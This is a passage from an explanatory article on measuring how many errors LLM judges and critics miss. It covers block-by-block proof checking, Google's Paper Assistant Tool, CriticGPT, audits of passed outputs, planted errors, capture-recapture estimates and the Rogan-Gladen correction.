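The judge in the example flags 390 of 10,000 outputs, or 3.9%. The formula gives (3.9 − 2) ÷ (40 − 2), which is the correct 5%. *Beyond Consensus* fits a more elaborate version to all fourteen writers and fourteen judges at once, using human labels for some of the writers. With labels for five writers, its estimate of the share of valid feedback from a sixth writer was off by at most 1.2 percentage points on average, compared with a maximum of 2.8 for the minority veto.

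The correction does not catch more errors. It also assumes that a judge's recall is the same for every writer, although recall tends to be lower for stronger writers. If the judge in the example had a recall of 20% on a new model's errors, it would flag 2.9% of the outputs, and a developer who still assumed 40% would estimate a base rate of 2.4% when the true rate is 5%.

### Checking a proof block by block

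Voting leaves each judge doing the same task. Barkallah and colleagues change the task, by rewriting a proof as a set of short blocks and checking each one separately. Their method has four steps:

1. **Rewriting.** A model divides the proof into lemmas and propositions. Each block states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The model has instructions not to repair or strengthen anything, and in most of the experiments further calls compare the rewrite with the original and correct discrepancies.
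2. **Checking.** A separate call checks each block. It receives the block, the assumptions that apply to it, and the statements of any earlier results the block uses. It takes those results as true, but checks that the block has met their conditions.
3. **Calibration.** Another call reviews all the objections, discards minor ones and mistakes introduced by the rewriting, and locates the remaining errors in the original proof.
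4. **Repetition.** The process can run several times, with the any-flag rule combining the results.

In one olympiad solution, an early proposition proved that a set could not contain both a number *d* and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 2 and −3. In the original, the two statements were far enough apart for a reader to miss the difference. The rewriting put the proposition next to the lemma that misused it, and the checker then flagged the error.

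On the research proofs in FirstProofGradingBench, a single run of the method had a recall of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the plain judge, at almost the same precision (0.77 and 0.76). With more runs, the method's recall rose to 0.71, while the plain judge's barely changed. Lowering the threshold would not normally raise recall without also reducing precision. But the test has only 24 errors, so the method caught about three more than the plain judge on a single run and four more with repeated runs.

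The other two tests provide some support for block checking. On research papers, it found more of the known errors than the plain judge and raised fewer flags that matched no known error, although it too missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. On a subset of the papers, it also beat the plain judge with smaller and larger versions of the same model. On the competition solutions in Hard2Verify, it caught about as many wrong steps as the plain judge over eight runs but wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

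Barkallah and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. A single call that checked the whole rewritten proof, rather than each block separately, still beat the plain judge, so the rewriting helps by itself. Checking each step of the original solution in its own call, with the whole solution for context, took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to reach the recall that the plain judge had after one call. Removing the judgment from the calibration step, so that every objection to a block counted, made the method worse than the plain judge.

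This method takes many model calls. A Hard2Verify solution becomes about ten blocks on average, so one run needs about ten calls to check them, another ten or so to check the rewriting, and a few more for the other steps. Each call is shorter than a check of the whole proof, and longer proofs don't make the calls longer. For the research proofs, Barkallah and colleagues saved money by rewriting each proof once and reusing the result for every run.

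The method also depends on an accurate rewrite. If the model silently fixes a gap while rewriting, it removes the error the judge was supposed to find. Barkallah and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics, where authors already write in lemmas and theorems, and an argument in an economics paper may be harder to divide into such units.

### Dividing a paper among reviewers

Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which Jayaram and colleagues built for mathematics and computer science, also divides the work but leaves the text as it is. One model sorts the paper's pages into segments by theme, such as theory or experiments. Segments can overlap and can include pages from different parts of the paper. The same model gives each segment a computing budget, with more for dense or difficult material.

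Other models then review the segments in depth. Each one has the whole paper for context but focuses on its own segment, so that several calls don't review the same section while another goes unchecked. A final model merges the reports, removes duplicates, and uses Google Search to catch invented references or theorems before it writes the review.

The tool found 26 of the 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT (89.7%), while a single call to the same model found 16 (55.2%). With so few errors, the tool's true recall could be anywhere from about 74% to 96%, but a gain of ten is too large to attribute to chance. In one paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of functions, but the tool constructed a counterexample, which showed that the main theorem's proof had failed.

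Jayaram and colleagues do not report precision on this test, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from better checking and how much from raising more objections. They designed the final step to remove false alarms but don't report how many remain.

The closest evidence on precision comes from a survey of researchers who chose to have the tool review their papers before the deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Of the 124 STOC respondents, 55.8% said its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact, as did 64.8% of the 733 ICML respondents. One of the most common complaints was that it wrongly called a proof incorrect. Yet over 90% of each group found it very or mostly helpful. At STOC, 11.6% said it had found a significant problem in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, compared with 35.4% at ICML.

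The survey covers earlier versions of the tool, which ran on an older model. The 857 respondents came from more than 4,700 reviewed submissions, so they may not be typical. They could also handle false alarms unusually easily, because a researcher who knows the proof can often dismiss in minutes a wrong objection that might take an outside referee hours.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to improve error detection by training CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, specifically to criticise code. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and explained it in writing. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. Contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors would rate highly.

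The planted bugs made the ratings more reliable, because the contractors knew of at least one real problem that a good critique should mention. Critics that OpenAI trained only on unaltered code did much worse. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors did reviewing the code themselves. OpenAI estimates that a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to miss as few bugs.

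Training appears to have made the critic more sensitive as well as changing its threshold. On natural errors that people had already found, CriticGPT had higher precision and higher recall than a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of computation. OpenAI then added a search that controlled the threshold directly. It generated 28 samples for each piece of code and chose the critique with the highest value of:

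quality score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

The quality score came from a model trained to predict the contractors' ratings. A larger length bonus favoured critiques that raised more bugs, both real and invented. The search therefore let OpenAI choose a balance between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones, but the paper acknowledges that nobody knew which balance would be best for training other models.

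People working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off between catching real problems and inventing false ones than models did alone. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as comprehensive as the originals and contained fewer invented problems. The contractors often deleted comments and added them less often, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

OpenAI also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second contractors who saw no critique gave such low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but the result shows that CriticGPT could find naturally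 occurring errors that a person had missed.

CriticGPT read short pieces of code with no access to other files, and its rate of invented problems remained high. Planted bugs also differ from the mistakes models make on their own, so CriticGPT's recall on planted bugs may not carry over to ordinary work.

### Letting the judge look things up and run the code

Being able to read the whole code base and run the program improved both the recall and the precision of OpenAI's code reviewer. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines may suspect that a function will fail when it receives an empty list. Reading the rest of the code to see whether anything passes it one, or running the function to see what happens, can confirm a real bug or dismiss a false alarm.

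Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5, when given only the changed lines, made many high-impact comments but also many wrong ones. Access to more than those lines improved the results, and training a model specifically for code review improved them further. For part of this evaluation, people rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Counting the important issues each reviewer raises can show that one finds more than another, but not what share of all bugs either one finds.

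Extra reasoning and extra access to the code base had somewhat different effects. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer different computing budgets, it caught a large share of the known serious issues even with a small fraction of the computation the model had used to write the code. Additional computation mostly reduced false alarms. Access also takes time, and reviewing only the changed lines is fastest. A developer choosing between eight quick reviews and one slower review with access to the code base should probably choose the slower one, because repeating a review cannot reveal what is in files the reviewer never opened.

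### What the extra computation buys

| Method | Effect on the trade-off | Computation for each output |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag rule over one judge's runs | Mostly a lower threshold, with some improvement if the runs miss different errors | One full check per run |
| Second round of review | Slightly more errors, many more false alarms | One more full check |
| Minority veto in *Beyond Consensus* | Mostly a lower threshold than a majority vote | Fourteen judges |
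| Block-by-block checking | Improvement on three mathematics tests, one of them very small | Over twenty mostly short calls per run |
| Paper Assistant Tool | Much higher recall, unknown effect on false alarms | Several deep reviews, with larger budgets for harder segments |
| CriticGPT's training | Improvement over a similar model without it | None after training; 28 samples if the search is used |
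| Access to the code base and execution | Improvement in OpenAI's tests | A longer review, plus running the code |

Several of the more successful methods search broadly for problems and then check the objections. The second check is done by the calibration step in block-by-block checking, by a final model with a search engine in the Paper Assistant Tool, and by contractors in CriticGPT's case. It adds little work because it covers only the flagged outputs. In the independent version of the example, eight runs with the any-flag rule flag 1,910 of the 10,000 outputs, so a second check adds 1,910 calls to the 80,000 already made. If it keeps 90% of the real errors and 20% of the false alarms, recall is 89%, the false alarm rate is 3%, and precision rises from 26% to 61%.

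The wide search takes most of the compute, and it takes more per extra error caught when errors are rare. If block-by-block checking raised recall from 54% to 66% on 10,000 outputs, 5% of them faulty, it would catch 60 more errors than the plain judge but need roughly 190,000 more calls, or about 3,000 per extra error. If half the outputs were faulty, it would need about 300 more calls per extra error.

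A cascade, which uses the thorough method only where a cheap judge is unsure, could save money, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that the errors Jev shared with other judges were most common among its most confident verdicts, which a cascade never passes on. The Paper Assistant Tool instead gives more computation to the most complex parts of a paper, even if nothing there has looked suspicious. A developer could likewise spend more on checking work where a missed error would do serious damage, so that a confident but mistaken first judge could not prevent the thorough check.

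## How can missed errors be counted when nobody has seen them?

A team can measure its judge's precision by checking the flags. To measure recall, it also needs to know how many errors are in the outputs the judge passed, which nobody normally reads. The team can estimate that number by auditing a random sample of passed outputs, planting errors, comparing two checkers, or replaying past incidents.

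### Auditing passed outputs

In the running example, the judge flagged 390 of 10,000 outputs and passed 9,610. Suppose people check every flag and confirm 200 errors, then read 300 passed outputs chosen at random and find 9 more. Those 9 errors are 3% of the sample, which implies about 290 missed errors among all 9,610 passed outputs and a recall of 200 ÷ 490, or 41%.

The true recall is 40%, but the audit alone gives only a rough estimate. With 9 errors in a sample of 300, the judge could have missed anywhere from about 150 to 540 errors, so the 95% range for recall is roughly 27% to 57%. Auditing 3,000 passed outputs would narrow that range to about 36% to 45%.

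If people can't check every flag, they can sample the flags as well. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) derives a minimum recall from the lowest plausible number of caught errors and the highest plausible number of missed ones. If people check 100 of the 390 flags and 51 are right, the judge probably caught at least 161 errors. Since it probably missed at most 540, its recall is at least 161 ÷ 701, or about 23%.

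Audits work badly when errors are rare, because a random sample may contain few or none, as *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) points out. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are faulty and the judge catches 9 of them. A random audit of 300 of the about 9,800 outputs the judge passed has a 3% chance of including the tenth. If the audit finds nothing, up to 1% of the passed outputs could still be faulty, and recall could be as low as 8%.

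*SemReuse* (2026), which deals with language models that search databases, gives formulas for how large a clean sample must be. If a judge caught *G* errors, a recall of at least *t* allows it to have missed no more than *G* × (1 − *t*) ÷ *t*. If *M* passed outputs contain *A* errors, the chance that a random sample of *m* includes none of them is at most:

(1 − *A* ÷ *M*)ᵐ

To claim 90% recall for a judge that caught 200 errors and passed 9,610 outputs, a team would have to audit about 1,250 of those outputs and find no errors. For the judge that caught 9 errors, the team would have to audit about 7,600 of the 9,800 outputs.

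A team can find more errors with the same effort by sampling suspicious outputs more often. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a policy. Items with higher risk scores are more likely to be selected, and the calculation gives less weight to items that were more likely to be selected, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the risk score is poor.

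Auditing suspicious outputs at a higher rate helps less with errors that the judge doesn't suspect. Suppose 200 of the 300 missed errors are among the 1,000 passed outputs that the judge found most suspicious. Auditing 150 of those and 150 of the other 8,610 would make the range for missed errors only about 15% narrower than a random audit of 300 would, because each output sampled from the larger group represents about 57 outputs. If 280 of the 300 errors were among the suspicious outputs, the range would be about half as wide as the random audit's.

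All these calculations assume that the auditors recognise every error they read. If they recognise only half, they will estimate that the judge missed 150 errors and that its recall is 57%. A second language model is a cheaper auditor, but it may miss the same errors as the first. Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, but compares the model's labels with majority votes of three people before relying on them.

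### Planting errors

A team that plants 100 errors in sound outputs knows how many there are to find. If the judge flags 60 of them, its recall on seeded errors is 60%. In the example, the judge caught 200 natural errors, so 60% recall would suggest that there were 200 ÷ 0.6, or about 333, in total and that it missed about 133. It actually missed 300, so these seeded errors would have been easier to catch than the natural ones. If it had flagged only 25 of the 100, the same calculation would suggest 600 missed errors.

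Seeded errors can be too easy to detect when people make them by changing one passage and leaving the rest of the paper as it was. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* changed numbers in an abstract so that they contradicted the results, added "p = 0.08" to a claim of significance, and reversed statements whose original versions the rest of the manuscript still supported. A judge can find many such errors by comparing two passages. An author who makes a real mistake may believe it and write the whole paper to agree with it, leaving no contradiction to find.

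Seeded errors can also be too hard to detect, as in FLAWS and OpenAI's training data for CriticGPT, where the researchers kept only errors that a model had missed at least once.

People can't always predict which errors a model will catch easily. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put errors into a table of data taken from published studies and had a language model check it. The model caught only one of ten wrong publication dates, though a wrong date is a very simple error to a person. It also missed two swapped columns and several swapped rows, which left 40 cells wrong, and it cited page numbers in support of those cells.

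Small samples also make estimates of recall imprecise. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an experiment in which Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found 7 of them. That result is compatible with a recall anywhere from 29% to 77%, though the survey takes it as a sign that models can match human experts at finding errors.

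Planting errors is more useful for comparing judges than for estimating how many natural errors a judge misses. A developer can test a judge on the same planted errors before and after changing its prompt, and can include dangerous errors too rare to turn up in an audit. But the judge that does better on planted errors may not do better on natural ones.

### Comparing two checkers

Suppose one judge finds 30 real errors in a set of documents, another finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second judge found 18 of the first judge's 30 errors, so its recall seems to be 60%. If its 24 errors are 60% of the total, there are 40. Together, the two judges found 36 different errors, which leaves 4 that neither found. In general:

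total errors ≈ errors found by A × errors found by B ÷ errors found by both

The mathematician George Pólya suggested this formula for two proofreaders in 1975, according to *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025). Ecologists call the method capture-recapture and use it to count animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord.

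The formula assumes that finding an error with one judge makes it no more or less likely that the other will find it. If there are 20 more errors that neither judge can find, the true total is 60, but the counts of 30, 24 and 18 stay the same, so the estimate is still 40. The more blind spots the judges share, the more the formula overestimates their recall. In the running example of 500 errors, two judges with 40% recall find 200 errors each. If their catches are independent, they have 80 in common and the formula gives the correct total. If the correlation between their catches is 0.5, they have 140 in common, and the formula gives a total of 286 and an estimated recall of 70% for each judge.

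Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies make many of the same errors, so a count based on two model judges is probably too low. Pairing a model with a person may help, but both can still miss difficult errors. The mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues provides a check because 30 of its 60 cases were known to be cancers. The software marked 10 of the cancers. Readers working without it caught 68% of all 30 and 90% of the 10 it marked. From those figures, the formula estimates about 23 cancers, 7 fewer than there were.

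Zhang and colleagues had two people separately label 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. The first found defects in 15 conversations and the second in 9, with 8 in common, which implies a total of about 17 defective conversations. By this estimate, the first annotator caught nearly 90% of them and the second about half. On review, 7 of the 8 conversations they disagreed on had real defects that one of them had missed, so labels from one careful person can be quite incomplete.

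The method also needs a record of which errors both checkers found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates for cases where inspectors kept only separate totals, but these are expected to be less precise. Webster and Kemp warn that even with a complete record, widely used versions of the formula often give estimates that are too small.

### Replaying past incidents

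A team can also collect outputs whose errors were found later, such as programs that crashed or papers that journals retracted, and test whether a judge flags those errors. The errors occurred naturally, and the team already knows that they mattered. CR-Bench does this with bugs that developers had to fix, and SPOT does it with errors that authors acknowledged.

A replay covers only errors that someone found. Son and colleagues narrowed about 27,000 comments, each pointing to a specific place in a paper, down to the 83 papers in SPOT. Their strict filters made the labels reliable, but the collection could not include errors that nobody had noticed.

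Jayaram and colleagues argue that a single model call on each arXiv submission would have caught more than half of the errors in the retracted papers they tested. This may be true of those papers, provided their authors had believed the flags, but it doesn't show that the check would catch half of the errors in all submissions. They also point out that reviewers rarely check every proof submitted to STOC, so many errors there are probably never discovered.

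If a judge was already in use, the incidents are mostly errors that it passed. A new judge that catches 30 of 50 such incidents would have prevented some harm, but it may miss errors that the old judge caught. A fair comparison also includes the old judge's correct flags. Developers who adjust a judge after each incident should set some incidents aside for testing, because recall on the incidents used for adjustment will rise even if the judge gets no better at finding new errors.

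### Correcting a measured error rate

Once a team has measured a judge's recall and false alarm rate, it can estimate the number of errors in later batches without another audit. The correction in *Beyond Consensus* builds on a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978. It subtracts the false alarm rate from the share of outputs flagged, then divides by recall minus the false alarm rate. In the example, the judge flags 3.9% of outputs, and the correction gives the true error rate of 5%, or 500 errors. With a recall of 40%, the judge misses 300 of them.

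Small mistakes in the two rates can change the estimated error rate a lot. The team will estimate a true error rate of 7.4% if it believes the false alarm rate is 1%, but 2.4% if it believes the false alarm rate is 3%. Measuring a false alarm rate that precisely takes many labelled examples. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two rates for a set of films was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected error rates were below zero.

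For rare errors, false alarms matter more than recall. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of views violate a policy and the labeller has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. With 90% recall, about half of the labeller's flags are wrong and the measured rate is almost double the true rate. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but applies the correction when the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

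The correction cannot estimate the error rate when a judge flags nothing. If the false alarm rate is also zero, the formula gives an error rate of zero for any recall above zero, and 0 ÷ 0, which has no value, for a recall of zero. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with the ordering agent's gate, which passed 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. They also calculated that if a gate flagged 10% of conversations, with a recall of 18% to 22% and a false alarm rate of 0% to 5%, the true error rate would be between 29% and 56%. They call this an illustration because they had not measured the false alarm rate and their recall figure counted patterns of problems rather than conversations.

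A judge that flags very little causes a similar problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model that decided whether two reviewers had made the same point about a paper. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 pairs of comments that made different points, a false alarm rate of 3.2%. Whenever it matched fewer than 3.2% of the pairs in a larger set, the corrected rate would have been negative, so the study set it to zero. But with 3 errors in 94 pairs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so a corrected rate of zero is weak evidence that none of the pairs truly matched.

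### Is the correction better than labelling by hand?

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the formula to language-model judges and gives confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In one example, the judge recognises 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and about 200 labelled answers are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide.

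The labels on those 200 answers could instead be used to estimate the error rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two uses, assuming that the judge could label unlimited further answers at no cost. When half the answers are wrong, a judge that recognises right and wrong answers equally well must classify at least 85% of each correctly for the correction to give the more precise estimate. When 5% are wrong, their formula requires about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

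The judge in the running example falls far short. By the same formula, the corrected estimate would have about four and a half times the variance of an estimate from hand labels alone. A team that wanted only the error rate would do better to label random outputs and ignore the judge.

Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's verdicts with human labels more efficiently. It starts with the share of all outputs that the judge flags, then adjusts it by the average difference between the judge's verdicts and human labels in a random sample. If the judge flags 3.9% of the outputs in the sample but people find errors in 5%, the method adds 1.1 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen formula gives when samples are large. A refined version gives the judge less weight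 when it is less informative. In the running example, even with a weak judge, this version would have about 18% less variance than hand labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample with the same error rate as the outputs being measured. Lee and colleagues showed that the Rogan-Gladen formula works even when the error rates differ, as long as the judge's recall and false alarm rate stay the same. A team can therefore measure those two rates on a set with many errors and use them to estimate the error rate in ordinary work.

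A judge's recall and false alarm rate often differ from one writer to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one set of rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge's recall minus its false alarm rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

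None of the corrections made up for such a weak judge. Measuring separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better. The refined version of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

### How labels change a published score

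Published figures for recall and precision depend on a list of known errors, which may be incomplete. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 known errors and 100 that nobody has found. A judge raises 200 flags, of which 60 match known errors, 20 point to unknown ones and 120 are wrong.

| | Scored against the known errors | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% |
| Recall | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% |

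Measured precision is a lower bound, as it was for the research papers in Barkallah and colleagues' study, because some flags counted as wrong are correct. Measured recall is usually too high, because people tend to find the easier errors first. It could be too low if the unknown errors are obvious ones in papers that nobody has read closely.

Son and colleagues advise readers who doubt that SPOT's labels are complete to look at recall instead of precision. Recall doesn't penalise a judge for finding unlisted errors. But a recall of 21.1% means only that the judge found 21.1% of the listed errors, and its recall on unlisted errors could be quite different.

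Measured recall also depends on the grader that compares flags with the list. Suppose a judge correctly describes 60 of 100 errors. With a strict grader that accepts only 70% of correct descriptions, measured recall is 42%. With a lenient grader that accepts all of them, and also accepts a wrong description for a quarter of the missed errors, it is 70%. Judges that raise more flags have more chances to have a wrong description accepted.

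Researchers also have to decide what counts as an error. The last step of Barkallah and colleagues' method follows a written instruction about how strict to be, because users' needs differ. An author may want to know about typos before publication, while someone checking whether a theorem holds may not. Two teams could run the same judge on the same proof and report different recall because only one team counts small gaps as errors.

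### What to state about a judge

A report on the judge in the example could read as follows:

> The judge flagged 390 of 10,000 outputs from ordinary use. People checked every flag and confirmed 200 errors, then audited 300 random passed outputs and found 9 more. Estimated recall is 41% (95% interval 27% to 57%) and the false alarm rate is 2%. About 4.9% of all outputs contain an error (3.5% to 7.4%). All the errors occurred naturally, and each output counts once, however many errors it contains.

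Readers can see from the interval that another judge with a measured recall of 50% may not be any better. Naming the source of the errors matters because a recall of 41% on natural errors is not comparable with 41% on seeded ones or on past incidents. The unit of counting matters because a judge can have a much higher recall on whole solutions than on single steps.

Without the base rate, readers can't tell what the judge's precision would be in their own work. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of whether language models can detect money laundering, keeps every illicit transaction from a larger collection but only two legal ones for each of them. A program that flags everything has a precision of 33.3% on this test and 0.123% on the full collection. The test therefore weights each legal transaction by the number it represents, so researchers can estimate precision at the original base rate.

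Fiedler recommends that researchers who report a corrected error rate name the correction method, give the judge's rates with intervals, and say whether they measured those rates separately for each model. If the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, he advises them to make a weaker claim rather than choose whichever method gives the most favourable result.
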